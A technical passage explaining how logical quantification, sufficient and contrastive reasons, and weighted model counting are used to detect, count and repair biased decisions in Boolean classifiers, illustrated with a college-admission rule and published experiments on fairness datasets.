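The CNF counterpart of consensus is resolution, which adds the clause α ∨ β whenever the formula contains x ∨ α and ¬x ∨ β. To obtain ∃X·Δ, a tester adds all such clauses for X, then drops every clause that mentions X. In the admission CNF, R occurs only as r, so resolution on R adds no clauses. Dropping the two clauses with r gives ∃R·Δ = (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w).

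Deleting literals can give the wrong result when a CNF has helper variables. Suppose the classifier admits everyone, and a converter adds a helper T that always copies R, with the clauses (¬t ∨ r) ∧ (t ∨ ¬r). Every applicant satisfies these clauses when T has the same value as R. Deleting the literals of R leaves ¬t ∧ t, which is false, so the test would report that every admission depends on hometown. This happens because the deletion requires a single value of T to work for both values of R, whereas T should change with R.

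### Circuits

Universal quantification passes through an "or" only if its two sides do not share the quantified variable. In a Decision-DNNF circuit they do share it, because each "or" branches on a variable:

(x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β)

Darwiche and Marquis first rewrite every branch as

(x ∨ β) ∧ (¬x ∨ α)

The two forms are equivalent because both reduce to α when X is true and to β when X is false. In the second form, the sides of each "or" share no variables, since neither α nor β contains X. The tester can then replace every protected literal, positive or negative, with "false". The rewriting and the replacement each take linear time. Without the rewriting, the replacement would turn (r ∧ e) ∨ (¬r ∧ e) into false instead of e.

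The method also applies to OBDDs, such as the four-node diagram for the points score. Working upwards from the last question, with N₂, N₃ and N₄ for the formulas at those nodes:

| Node | Original branch | Rewritten branch | After setting r and ¬r to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (hometown) | (r ∧ true) ∨ (¬r ∧ false) | (r ∨ false) ∧ (¬r ∨ true) | false |
| 3 (exam) | (e ∧ N₄) ∨ (¬e ∧ false) | (e ∨ false) ∧ (¬e ∨ N₄) | false |
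| 2 (exam) | (e ∧ true) ∨ (¬e ∧ N₄) | (e ∨ N₄) ∧ (¬e ∨ true) | e |
| 1 (grades) | (g ∧ N₂) ∨ (¬g ∧ N₃) | (g ∨ N₃) ∧ (¬g ∨ N₂) | g ∧ e |

The college admits people regardless of hometown if they have good grades and passed the exam, since those two alone reach the pass mark.

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) branches on whole formulas instead of single variables. Each of its "or"s has the form (p₁ ∧ s₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ sₙ), where exactly one of the p's is true for any given instance. The tester rewrites this as (¬p₁ ∨ s₁) ∧ … ∧ (¬pₙ ∨ sₙ) and again replaces the protected literals with "false". Building the negations at most doubles the size of the circuit, so this also takes linear time.

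| Form of Δ | How to obtain ∀X·Δ | Cost | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | delete protected literals | linear time | CNF |
| DNF listing all prime implicants | drop terms with protected literals | linear time | DNF |
| other DNF | add consensus terms, then drop | can grow exponentially | DNF |
| Decision-DNNF | rewrite branches, set protected literals to false | linear time | NNF circuit |
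| SDD | rewrite branches, set protected literals to false | linear time | NNF circuit |

The result for the two circuit types is a circuit in negation normal form (NNF), which means only that negations apply to single variables. A tester can evaluate such a circuit on any given applicant in one pass. But finding out whether any possible applicant satisfies it may take a long search, because rewriting the branches can destroy the structure that made the original circuit easy to search. Darwiche and Marquis also point out that a polynomial-time method for applying ∀ and ∃ in alternation to an OBDD would imply that P = NP.

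Quantification is harder when the result must stay in the original form. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* shows that existentially quantifying one variable out of an OBDD takes polynomial time, but that no polynomial-time method can do this for an arbitrary set of variables and return an OBDD. The same results hold for ∀, because an OBDD is easy to negate. *On the Role of Canonicity in Bottom-up Knowledge Compilation* (2014) extends the negative result to SDDs. *On Compiling DNNFs without Determinism* (2017) gives a family of functions that have small d-DNNF circuits but require exponentially large ones after even a single variable is existentially quantified.

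These are worst cases, and a tester who builds an OBDD can often avoid them by putting the protected features last in the order of questions. If the diagram contains no redundant questions, an instance then reaches a question about a protected feature exactly when the decision on that instance is biased. In the points-score diagram, the applicants who reach the hometown question are those with exactly one of good grades and a passed exam. The tester obtains ∀X·Δ by replacing every question about a protected feature with "reject", and ∃X·Δ by replacing every such question with "admit". Neither replacement makes the diagram larger, but the diagram may already be much larger with this order than with another.

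All these representations at least let a tester fix features quickly. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) studies an exception, which gives each instance the label of the closest stored example. This representation has no polynomial-time method for fixing an arbitrary set of features, and it is still not known whether one exists for a single feature.

### Several protected features at once

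With two protected features X and Y, a tester might compute ∀X·Δ and ∀Y·Δ separately and count a decision as unbiased if it satisfies both. This misses decisions that change only when both features change. Darwiche and Marquis illustrate the problem with

Δ = (x ∨ y) ∧ z

and the instance (x, y, z). Deleting x gives ∀X·Δ = y ∧ z, and deleting y gives ∀Y·Δ = x ∧ z. The instance satisfies both. But deleting x and y together empties the first clause, so ∀X,Y·Δ is false and every positive decision is biased. Changing the instance to (¬x, ¬y, z) does turn the decision negative.

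The earlier decision on Bob, a man from a rich hometown, has the same structure, because that classifier reduces to (m ∨ r) ∧ g for applicants who failed the exam.

To test the features jointly, the tester quantifies X out of Δ, then quantifies Y out of the result. In the example, Δ accepts three instances: (x, y, z), (x, ¬y, z) and (¬x, y, z). Quantifying X removes (x, ¬y, z) because its acceptance depends on x. This leaves (x, y, z) with no accepted neighbour with ¬y, so quantifying Y removes it too.

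Some decisions are still unbiased under joint testing. For example, the classifier rejects (x, y, ¬z) because z is false, and would do so whatever the values of X and Y.

### Features and outcomes with more than two values

If a protected feature X has k values, ∀X·Δ is the "and" of k versions of Δ, each with X fixed to a different value, and ∃X·Δ is their "or". The proof of the four formulas still works if 2ⁿ is replaced by the number of combinations of protected values.

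In the age and BMI tree from Darwiche's tutorial, the BMI threshold for a yes is 30 for the youngest group, 27 for the middle group and 25 for the oldest. If age is protected, the output is yes for all ages when BMI is 30 or above, and no for all ages when it is below 25. Every decision is biased when BMI is at least 25 but below 30.

The tester has to try every combination of values for the protected features, not just one alternative. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) describes a patient, Susan, who is at least 55, is overweight and has blood type A. A classifier classifies her as susceptible to a disease. Changing only her weight or only her blood type does not alter the decision. Weight has three values and blood type has four, so there are six ways to change both, and three of them alter the decision. Normal weight with type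 AB alters it, for example, but underweight with type B does not. If weight and blood type were protected features, the decision would be biased, and a tester who tried only underweight with type B would miss the bias.

The rules for formulas carry over too. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, prove that universal quantification still passes through every "and", and through an "or" whose sides do not share the feature. Suppose a college serves three regions and a literal can state a set of them, so that x₁₂ means "region 1 or 2". Its rule is

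Δ = (x₁₂ ∨ e) ∧ (x₁₃ ∨ g)

Applicants from region 1 get in automatically, those from region 2 need good grades (g), and those from region 3 must have passed the exam (e). Deleting the region literals gives ∀X·Δ = e ∧ g, which is the conjunction of the three regional rules.

Clauses that are always true are harder to spot here. The clause x₁₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ e is true of everyone because x₁₂ and x₃ together cover all three regions, even though no literal appears alongside its negation. Merging the region literals in each clause before deleting them reveals such clauses.

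A classifier with more than two outcomes has one formula for each outcome, and the tester quantifies the protected features out of each formula. Darwiche's tutorial gives an example with features X, Y and Z, each with three values. Outcome 2 requires x₃ and z₂. Outcome 3 requires x₃, either z₁ or z₃, and either y₂ or y₃. Every other case gets outcome 1. If Y is protected, outcome-2 decisions are unbiased because they don't depend on Y, but every outcome-3 decision is biased because changing Y to y₁ would change the outcome to 1.

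### Proving that no decision is biased

Checking one decision for bias is easy when there are few protected features. With one binary protected feature, it takes two runs of the classifier. Showing that a classifier makes no biased decision on any possible instance can be far harder.

A pair of instances that proves bias is easy to check by comparing their unprotected features and running the classifier on both. Deciding whether a classifier makes a biased decision is therefore in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. The opposite problem, deciding whether it makes none, is in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has such a proof.

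Cooper and Bousdira prove that the second question is also coNP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in coNP. They start from a problem already known to be coNP-complete: deciding whether a DNF formula Φ is true under every assignment. Given any such Φ, add a new feature R, make it the only protected feature, and define the classifier

Δ = r ∨ Φ

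This classifier accepts everyone with r and applies Φ to everyone else, so Δ is true when R is fixed to true and reduces to Φ when R is fixed to false. A decision therefore depends on R exactly when Φ is false of the profile, and the classifier is unbiased if and only if Φ is always true. Any method that could quickly certify classifiers as unbiased could also quickly determine whether Φ is always true.

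In admissions terms, the college admits everyone from a rich hometown and applies a complicated rule to everyone else. It is unbiased only if that rule rejects nobody, and checking whether a complicated rule ever rejects anybody can be hard. The proof uses a single protected feature and a classifier in DNF, so restricting the problem to either does not make it easy in general.

With a CNF, a tester can always write down the formula for the biased decisions quickly, because quantifying a CNF takes linear time, but finding out whether anyone satisfies that formula can still be hard. Let Ψ be any CNF and let Δ = r ∧ Ψ. The tester can immediately see that ∀R·Δ is false. But whether any biased decision exists depends on whether anyone satisfies Ψ, and this is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

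Completeness rules out a polynomial-time test for all classifiers only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Even then, the worst case might not take exponential time, and many classifiers are easy to test. For a decision tree, a tester can use the formula (∃X·Δ) ∧ (∃X·¬Δ). Deleting the protected literals from the admitting paths gives the first half, and deleting them from the rejecting paths gives the second. The tree is biased if and only if, after these deletions, some admitting path is consistent with some rejecting path. With 50 paths of each kind, checking every pair takes 2,500 comparisons.

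Checking for bias is even easier with an OBDD that has no redundant tests, because a feature appears in the diagram only if some decision depends on it. The classifier is therefore unbiased exactly when no protected feature appears. Building the OBDD is the hard part, because it may be too large.

### Two ways to repair a biased classifier

Quantification can also remove the bias from a classifier. The strict repair replaces Δ with ∀X·Δ, which accepts a person only if Δ would accept them with every combination of protected values. The lenient repair replaces Δ with ∃X·Δ, for which one accepted combination is enough. Neither formula depends on a protected feature, so neither classifier makes a biased decision. To apply either repair without deriving a formula, an institution can run the existing model on each person with every combination of protected values. Under the strict repair it accepts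 the person if all the runs are positive, and under the lenient repair if any run is.

Darwiche and Marquis show that ∀X·Δ is the weakest formula that implies Δ and does not depend on X. So among the unbiased classifiers that accept nobody the original rejects, the strict repair accepts the most people. This is because any such classifier that accepts α must also accept every instance with α's profile. The original then accepts all of those instances too, so ∀X·Δ is true of α. Similarly, ∃X·Δ is the strongest formula that Δ implies and that does not depend on X, so the lenient repair accepts the fewest people among the unbiased classifiers that reject nobody the original accepts.

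For the admission classifier, the strict repair is e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w), which applies the rule for other hometowns to everyone. The lenient repair applies the rule for rich hometowns to everyone:

∃R·Δ = (g ∧ w) ∨ (e ∧ (g ∨ w ∨ ¬f))

Among people who passed the exam but have neither good grades nor work experience, the lenient repair oddly admits repeat applicants and rejects first-time ones. The original classifier did this only to applicants from rich hometowns, but the repair does it to everyone.

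Neither repair is useful if the protected feature reverses the rule. One example is the college that admits applicants from rich hometowns who pass the exam and applicants from other hometowns who fail it. No profile gets in with both kinds of hometown, so the strict repair admits nobody. Every profile gets in with one of them, so the lenient repair admits everybody.

An institution can also leave the unbiased decisions alone and choose an outcome for each mixed profile separately. The admission classifier has six mixed profiles, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such repairs, including the strict and lenient ones. Each repair changes six decisions, because every mixed profile covers one admission and one rejection, and one of them has to change.

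With more than two protected values, some repairs change fewer decisions than others. In the age and BMI tree, profiles are mixed in two BMI ranges. From 25 up to 27, only the oldest group gets a yes, and from 27 up to 30, the two older groups do. The strict repair requires a BMI of at least 30 from everyone, and the lenient repair requires at least 25. Each changes the decision for three of the six combinations of age group and BMI range. A threshold of 27 for everyone changes only two, giving a no to people aged 40 or over with a BMI from 25 up to 27 and a yes to people under 18 with a BMI from 27 up to 30.

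## Judging one decision from its reasons

A college may have to tell applicants why it admitted or rejected them. The reasons for a decision show whether it depends on the applicant's hometown and what else it depends on, while running the classifier again with a different hometown shows only the first.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, when no proper subset of it does. Logically, it is a prime implicant of Δ (for an admission) or ¬Δ (for a rejection) whose literals are all true of the applicant. Other papers call it a PI-explanation or an abductive explanation.

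The first-time applicant from earlier, (e, f, g, w, r), has the sufficient reason {e, f, g}, because the classifier admits anyone who passed the exam, is applying for the first time and has good grades. All three features are needed, since dropping any one would let the reason cover someone the classifier rejects. Without e, it would cover a person who failed the exam and isn't from a rich hometown. Without f, it would cover a repeat applicant who isn't from a rich hometown, and without g, a first-time applicant with neither good grades nor work experience.

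The admission classifier has six prime implicants for admission. Each one is a reason for every applicant who has all its characteristics.

| Prime implicant | First-time applicant (e, f, g, w, r) | Repeat applicant (e, ¬f, g, w, r) |
|---|---|---|
| e, f, g | reason | |
| e, f, w | reason | |
| e, g, r | reason | reason |
| e, w, r | reason | reason |
| g, w, r | reason | reason |
| e, ¬f, r | | reason |

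The first-time applicant has five reasons, two of them without r. The repeat applicant has four, and all four contain r.

### The every-reason criterion

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased if and only if every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. The first-time applicant's admission is therefore unbiased and the repeat applicant's is biased, which agrees with the earlier check by hand. The proof has two halves:

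1. Suppose some sufficient reason contains no protected feature. Changing the applicant's protected features leaves all the characteristics in that reason as they were, and they guarantee the decision. So the decision stays the same, and it is unbiased.
2. Suppose the decision is unbiased. It then stays the same however the protected features change, so the applicant's unprotected characteristics guarantee it on their own. Drop them one at a time for as long as the rest still guarantee the decision. The set that remains is a sufficient reason, and it contains no protected feature.

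A decision can be biased even if its sufficient reasons don't all contain the same protected feature. Bob, the man from a rich hometown who had good grades but failed the exam, applied to a college with the rule g ∧ (e ∨ m ∨ r), where M (being a man) and R (coming from a rich hometown) are protected. His admission has two sufficient reasons, {g, m} and {g, r}. Each contains a protected feature, so the admission is biased, but no protected feature is in both. Someone who looked for one protected feature common to all the reasons would wrongly conclude that the decision is unbiased.

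Darwiche and Hirth call a characteristic necessary if it appears in every reason for a decision, and show that changing exactly one necessary characteristic always changes the decision. The repeat applicant's only necessary characteristic is r, and Bob's is g, which is unprotected.

The college can also use the reasons to word its letter to the applicant. Darwiche and Hirth reserve "because" for decisions that have only one sufficient reason. If the repeat applicant were not from a rich hometown, the classifier would reject them, and the only sufficient reason would be {¬f, ¬r}. The college would have to write that it rejected them because they had applied before and did not come from a rich hometown.

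When a decision has several reasons, an "even if" statement can be more helpful. The applicant (e, f, g, w, ¬r) gets in for two reasons, {e, f, g} and {e, f, w}. The applicant would get in even without work experience, because they passed the exam, are applying for the first time and have good grades.

### What an unbiased decision can reveal about the classifier

Three of the first-time applicant's reasons contain r, although the admission is unbiased. Darwiche and Hirth prove in a second theorem that a classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. That decision may itself be unbiased.

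The proof shows how to construct two applicants who differ only in protected features and get different decisions. For the reason {e, g, r}, the steps are:

1. Remove the protected characteristic, which leaves {e, g}. These two can't guarantee admission, because otherwise {e, g, r} would not have been a sufficient reason.
2. Find someone with e and g whom the classifier rejects. Fixing E and G to true reduces Δ to f ∨ r, so the rejected people are those with ¬f and ¬r. One of them is (e, ¬f, g, w, ¬r).
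3. Put the protected characteristic back, which gives (e, ¬f, g, w, r). This person has the whole reason {e, g, r}, so the classifier admits them.

The person in step 3 is the repeat applicant. The college could have discovered the biased decision on that person using only the formula and the first-time applicant's file. Starting from {g, w, r} instead leads to a different pair, such as (¬e, f, g, w, r) and (¬e, f, g, w, ¬r).

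A decision whose reasons contain no protected feature doesn't show that the classifier is unbiased. Neither of the two reasons for admitting (e, f, g, w, ¬r) contains a protected feature, but the classifier is still biased. This applicant differs only in hometown from the first-time applicant from the rich hometown, yet only the reasons for the latter's decision reveal the bias.

Ignatiev and colleagues doubt that such a decision should count as fair. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to anyone who is unemployed or a woman, and an unemployed woman asks whether it refused her because of her sex. The bank can answer that it would have refused an unemployed man too, but she can reply that it would have refused her even if she had a job. Her refusal has two sufficient reasons, one fair and one unfair. Ignatiev and colleagues call a decision "existentially fair" if at least one of its reasons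 is free of protected features, and "universally fair" if all of them are.

A decision is existentially fair exactly when it is unbiased. The bank's answer is correct about the decision, but it leaves out that the rule is biased, because the rule refuses a loan to an employed woman and grants one to an employed man. Universal fairness captures the woman's complaint, and a classifier makes no biased decisions exactly when all its decisions are universally fair. The disagreement is over whether a biased rule wrongs a person who would have received the same decision whatever their protected features. Logic doesn't settle that, but an honest explanation to the woman would give both reasons.

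Universal fairness also seems harder to check for one decision than for all of them. A single pair of applicants can disprove it for the whole classifier. Disproving it for one decision requires finding a reason that includes a protected feature, and whether something is a reason depends on every applicant who shares the characteristics it lists. Ignatiev and colleagues place the one-decision problem in a class that is probably harder than coNP, and conjecture that it is among the hardest problems in that class.

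### Computing all the reasons at once

A decision can have too many sufficient reasons to list. If a classifier requires at least one of a₁ and b₁, at least one of a₂ and b₂, and so on for 20 pairs, then an applicant with all 40 characteristics has 2²⁰ sufficient reasons, more than a million. Darwiche and Hirth therefore work with the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". It can be written compactly, and the sufficient reasons can be recovered from it because they are exactly its prime implicants.

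They compute it from a Decision-DNNF circuit, such as an OBDD. For a rejection, the circuit must represent ¬Δ. The admission classifier has this circuit, with N₂ and N₃ as names for its inner parts:

Δ = (e ∧ N₂) ∨ (¬e ∧ g ∧ w ∧ r)

N₂ = (f ∧ N₃) ∨ (¬f ∧ r)

N₃ = g ∨ (¬g ∧ w)

The first operation, consensus, is applied here to a circuit instead of a list of terms. Wherever the circuit branches on a variable x, as in (x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β), consensus adds the option α ∧ β. This doesn't change any decision, because if α and β both hold, one of the two original options also holds. The second operation, filtering, replaces every literal that is false of the applicant with "false".

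| Part | After consensus | Filtered for the repeat applicant | Filtered for the first-time applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₃ | g ∨ (¬g ∧ w) ∨ w | g ∨ w | g ∨ w |
| N₂ | (f ∧ N₃) ∨ (¬f ∧ r) ∨ (N₃ ∧ r) | r ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w) | (f ∨ r) ∧ (g ∨ w) |
| Δ | (e ∧ N₂) ∨ (¬e ∧ g ∧ w ∧ r) ∨ (N₂ ∧ g ∧ w ∧ r) | r ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w) ∧ (e ∨ (g ∧ w)) | (f ∨ r) ∧ (g ∨ w) ∧ (e ∨ (g ∧ w ∧ r)) |

The last row contains the two complete reasons. Multiplying them out and removing redundant terms gives the four reasons for the repeat applicant and the five for the first-time applicant.

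The tester can check for bias without multiplying out the complete reason, by replacing every unprotected literal in it with "true". For the repeat applicant this leaves r, so the admission depends on hometown. For the first-time applicant it leaves "true", so the admission is unbiased. Consensus, filtering and this check each take time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many reasons there are. The check is fast because a filtered circuit never contains both a literal and its negation.

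Filtering without first taking consensus gives wrong answers. For the first-time applicant, filtering the original circuit leaves only e ∧ f ∧ g, which is one of the five reasons. The four missing reasons include all three that contain r, which are the evidence that the classifier is biased. A circuit that branches on hometown first has the form (r ∧ Δ|r) ∨ (¬r ∧ Δ|¬r), and filtering removes the second half. Everything left requires r, so the unbiased admission would look biased.

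### Quantifying literals

Darwiche and Marquis later recognised that consensus followed by filtering is a form of universal quantification, applied to literals instead of variables. For a literal ℓ, they define

∀ℓ·Δ = (ℓ ∨ (Δ|¬ℓ)) ∧ (Δ|ℓ)

This formula is true of the people Δ accepts, except those whose acceptance depends on having ¬ℓ. Quantifying both literals of a variable, in either order, is the same as quantifying the variable.

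Quantifying over a single literal tests for bias in one direction. In the admission example, ∀¬r·Δ leaves out everyone who got in only thanks to a rich hometown, while ∀r·Δ is equivalent to Δ because nobody gets in thanks to a hometown that isn't rich.

Quantifying all the literals of an instance gives the complete reason for its decision. In a CNF, this means deleting every literal that is false of the applicant. The repeat applicant lacks f, so the clause f ∨ r shrinks to r:

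(e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ r) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ r ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w)

This is equivalent to the complete reason from the circuit. Deleting the protected literals as well leaves the fourth clause empty, so the admission is biased.

An admission is therefore unbiased exactly when every clause of Δ contains an unprotected characteristic of the applicant, which can be checked by hand. The first-time applicant passes, with e in the first three clauses, f in the fourth and g in the fifth. Bob fails at e ∨ m ∨ r because the two characteristics he has in that clause, m and r, are both protected. For a rejection, the same test applies to the clauses of ¬Δ.

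### Incomplete and approximate explanations

Many explanation programs return only one reason. For the first-time applicant, such a program might return {e, g, r}, and a reader who saw the hometown there would probably call the admission biased, even though it is unbiased. If the program returned {e, f, g} instead, the reader would have no hint that the classifier is biased. A reason without protected features proves that the decision is unbiased, but the classifier may still be biased. If the reason includes a protected feature, the classifier is biased, but the reader can't tell whether the decision is biased unless that is the only reason.

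Some programs list several reasons but not all. Darwiche and Hirth trace this to algorithms that compute a prime implicant cover, a set of prime implicants that is large enough to reproduce the formula but may leave some out. Their example is

Δ = (x ∧ z) ∨ (y ∧ ¬z)

The two terms are a cover, but x ∧ y is also a prime implicant. The instance (x, y, z) therefore has two sufficient reasons, {x, z} and {x, y}, and a program that relies on the cover may find only {x, z}. If Z is protected, the tester will then wrongly report a biased decision, because changing z to ¬z leaves the decision positive. If Y is protected instead, the tester will miss {x, y}, the only reason for this decision that proves the classifier is biased.

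Other programs return sets that are not sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth describe LIME and Anchor, two well-known explanation programs, as computing approximations of sufficient reasons. An approximation can be too small. The set {e, g} for the repeat applicant doesn't include hometown, but it doesn't guarantee admission either, so it doesn't show that the decision is unbiased. An approximation can also be too large. The set {e, f, g, r} guarantees admission, but it would do so without r, so the presence of r is not evidence of bias. Both theorems hold only for exact reasons, so a tester using an explanation from such a program should first check that it guarantees the decision and that every part of it is needed.

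### Contrastive explanations

A rejected applicant may care more about what would have changed the decision than about the reasons for it. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of characteristics such that changing all of them, and nothing else, changes the decision.

*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who applies for a loan. She is employed and rents a flat in the city centre. The lender rejects her because it accepts only employed people who are male or own property. The sufficient reason for the rejection is that she is not male and owns no property. "Not male" is a contrastive explanation by itself, because a man with the same job and flat would get the loan, and so is "owns no property", because Alice would get the loan if she owned property.

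A decision is biased exactly when it has a contrastive explanation made up only of protected features. If sex is protected, Alice's rejection is biased. This is equivalent to the original definition, because if changing some protected features changes the decision, then a smallest set of changes that does so is a contrastive explanation. It is useful for identifying the features that have to change together. The explanation is {r} for the repeat applicant and {m, r} for Bob, so changing only Bob's sex or only his hometown would not change his decision.

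Every sufficient reason shares at least one characteristic with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing the characteristics in the contrastive explanation would leave the sufficient reason intact, and the decision could not change. So if a contrastive explanation contains only protected features, every sufficient reason must contain a protected feature, as the every-reason criterion requires.

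Liu and Lorini express this in a modal logic, a logic with operators for necessity and possibility. Their operator [X] means "necessarily, as long as the features in X keep their values". If N is the set of unprotected features and t(c) means that the decision is c, then [N]t(c) means that the decision is c whatever the protected features are. An applicant's decision c is unbiased when [N]t(c) is true of them. For binary decisions, [N]t(c) plays the same role as ∀X·Δ for admissions and ∀X·¬Δ for rejections.

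### Early tests on trained models

In 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues tried the logical approach on four public datasets common in fairness research. The datasets record whether criminal defendants reoffended (Compas), whether people earn more than $50,000 a year (Adult), whether borrowers are good credit risks (German), and whether firefighters qualified for promotion (Ricci). The experiments tested datasets and whole classifiers, not the reasons for single decisions.

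Ignatiev and colleagues first searched each dataset for pairs of people that make it biased by their definition. They found such pairs in Compas and Adult for every protected feature, and none in German or Ricci. The result for German is weak evidence of fairness because the dataset has only 1,000 people, described by 21 features, so few of them are likely to match on every unprotected feature. They also point out that adding a bank account number to the unprotected features would make any dataset pass.

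Next they trained boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, with 50 trees per class and three levels of questions per tree. They trained ten models on each dataset, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and tested every model for bias on each protected feature separately. An SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to handle arithmetic, searched all possible inputs for a pair that would prove bias.

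| Dataset | Yes-or-no features after encoding | Tests | Average time (seconds) | Longest time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 46 | 60 | 0.56 | 3.37 |
| Adult | 65 | 20 | 12.22 | 63.77 |
| German | 1,073 | 20 | 87.08 | 1,062.32 |
| Ricci | 235 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The models failed 108 of the 110 tests. The two passes were Compas models tested for the race category "Other". The failure rate is less damning than it sounds, because one pair of possible inputs is enough for a failure and the models were not trained to avoid using protected features. Compas also has a separate yes-or-no feature for each race, so changing only one can describe a person who belongs to two races or to none. In these tests, a laptop could search the whole input space of a medium-sized model, usually within minutes.

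The last experiment built classifiers as short lists of if-then rules that can't use protected features. For Ricci, two rules fitted all the data but contained 68 literals, while four rules with seven literals in total reached 97.5 percent accuracy. For Compas, the best possible accuracy without protected features was 69.73 percent, and the rule sets that reached it had hundreds of literals. A set of five short rules got 66.32 percent. Some of the shortfall from 100 percent would remain even with protected features, because Compas contains people with identical descriptions and different outcomes, and no classifier can be right about all of them.

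The 2026 paper by Cooper and Bousdira continues the theoretical work and reports no new experiments. It adopts the existential standard for single decisions, under which a decision is fair if at least one reason for it contains no protected features. When some combinations of features are impossible, it uses a stricter definition of a reason. For whole classifiers, it leaves the choice between the existential and universal standards to the people who know the application.

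## Counting the biased decisions

One pair of instances is enough to make a classifier biased, so the yes-or-no test gives the same result for a small problem as for a large one. A college fails whether hometown matters for a single pair among a billion possible applicants or the college reverses its whole admission rule for people from rich hometowns. The trained models that Ignatiev and colleagues examined failed almost every test, so the results give a tester little help in choosing between models or checking whether retraining has improved one.

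Model counting means computing how many assignments make a formula true. Applying it to the formulas for biased and unbiased decisions gives the number of each.

### The admission classifier in numbers

The admission classifier has 16 profiles when hometown (R) is protected, and each covers two instances, one for each kind of hometown. Regardless of hometown, the classifier admits three profiles and rejects seven. Its decision on the other six depends on hometown.

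| | Unbiased | Biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Rejected | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 32 |

So 37.5 percent of the decisions are biased, including half of the admissions and 30 percent of the rejections. The six biased admissions are the "six classes of applicants" that Darwiche and Marquis mention when they derive the formula.

There are as many biased admissions as biased rejections. This always happens with a single binary protected feature, because each profile whose outcome depends on that feature gives one admission and one rejection.

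For a larger classifier, the tester can get these numbers by subtraction. The biased admissions are the instances that satisfy Δ but not ∀R·Δ, so here there are 12 − 6 = 6. All the biased decisions are the instances that satisfy ∃R·Δ but not ∀R·Δ, so there are 18 − 6 = 12. The tester has to count every formula over the same features, including R. R does not occur in ∀R·Δ = e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w), so a program that counts only over the variables in that formula will return 3 instead of 6, and the subtraction will give nine biased admissions instead of six.

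The original classifier admits 12 of the 32 instances. The strict repair ∀R·Δ admits 6, half as many as the original, and the lenient repair ∃R·Δ admits 18, 50% more than the original.

### Protecting a second feature

Suppose the college also protects F, which records whether someone is applying for the first time. There are now eight profiles with four instances each, and the classifier is inconsistent on five of them:

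| Profile | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| e, g, w | 3 | 1 |
| e, g, ¬w | 3 | 1 |
| e, ¬g, w | 3 | 1 |
| e, ¬g, ¬w | 1 | 3 |
| ¬e, g, w | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

The two totals differ because a profile with four instances can split three to one. All 12 admissions are now biased, along with 8 of the 20 rejections. The strict repair would admit no instances, and the lenient repair would admit 20.

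Testing R and F separately would miss some of the biased decisions. With only R protected, 12 decisions are biased, and with only F protected, 8 are. Four decisions appear in both groups, so the separate tests find 16 biased decisions, while the joint test finds 20. The four extra decisions change only when both features change. One of them is the admission of the first-time applicant (e, f, g, w, r), which was unbiased when only hometown was protected. A repeat applicant from elsewhere with the same exam result, grades and work experience would be rejected.

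### Weighting instances by how common they are

A plain count treats all 32 instances as equally common. Weighted model counting gives each instance a probability and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the formula. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) describe the simplest version in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*. Each variable X has a weight between 0 and 1. The literal x gets that weight, ¬x gets 1 minus that weight, and the weight of an instance is the product of the weights of its literals. Multiplying the weights assumes that the features are independent.

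Suppose that 90 percent of applicants pass the exam, 80 percent are applying for the first time, half have good grades, half have work experience and 20 percent come from a rich hometown. The profiles that the classifier treats inconsistently satisfy (e ∧ ¬f) ∨ (¬e ∧ g ∧ w), and the two parts exclude each other:

- e ∧ ¬f has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- ¬e ∧ g ∧ w has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

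So 20.5 percent of decisions are biased. One fifth of the applicants affected come from a rich hometown, so the college admits 4.1 percent of all applicants because their hometown is rich and rejects 16.4 percent because theirs is not. Biased admissions and rejections were equal in number in the plain count, but here the rejections are four times as common because most applicants don't come from a rich hometown.

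The total of 20.5 percent does not depend on how common rich hometowns are, because the formula for inconsistent profiles does not contain R. The split between biased admissions and biased rejections depends on both R and how hometown is related to the other features. Suppose only people from rich hometowns can afford to apply twice, and all of them do. Every feature is as common as before, and 20.5 percent of decisions are still biased, but the college now admits 18.5 percent of applicants because of their hometown and rejects only 2 percent for lack of a rich one. A tester who knows only how common each feature is cannot tell these two situations apart.

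Weighted counting can handle dependent features if the tester has a model of how they depend on each other. A Bayesian network is one such model, and Zhang, Ge and Ma note that questions about it can be turned into weighted counting problems.

### Which share answers which question

The same classifier gives quite different percentages depending on what the tester divides by. The weighted figures here use the independent probabilities above.

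| Question | Divide by | Plain count | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the decision depend on hometown? | all decisions | 37.5% | 20.5% |
| How many of those admitted owe it to their hometown? | admissions | 50% | 7.1% |
| How many of those rejected would get in from a rich hometown? | rejections | 30% | 39.1% |
| How many people from other hometowns lose a place because of it? | applicants with ¬r | 37.5% | 20.5% |

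Bias is more common among admissions than among rejections in the unweighted count, but weighting makes it more common among rejections. A college that reported only the 7.1 percent would be accurate about its students but would leave out the applicants it rejected, two in five of whom would have been admitted if they had come from a rich hometown.

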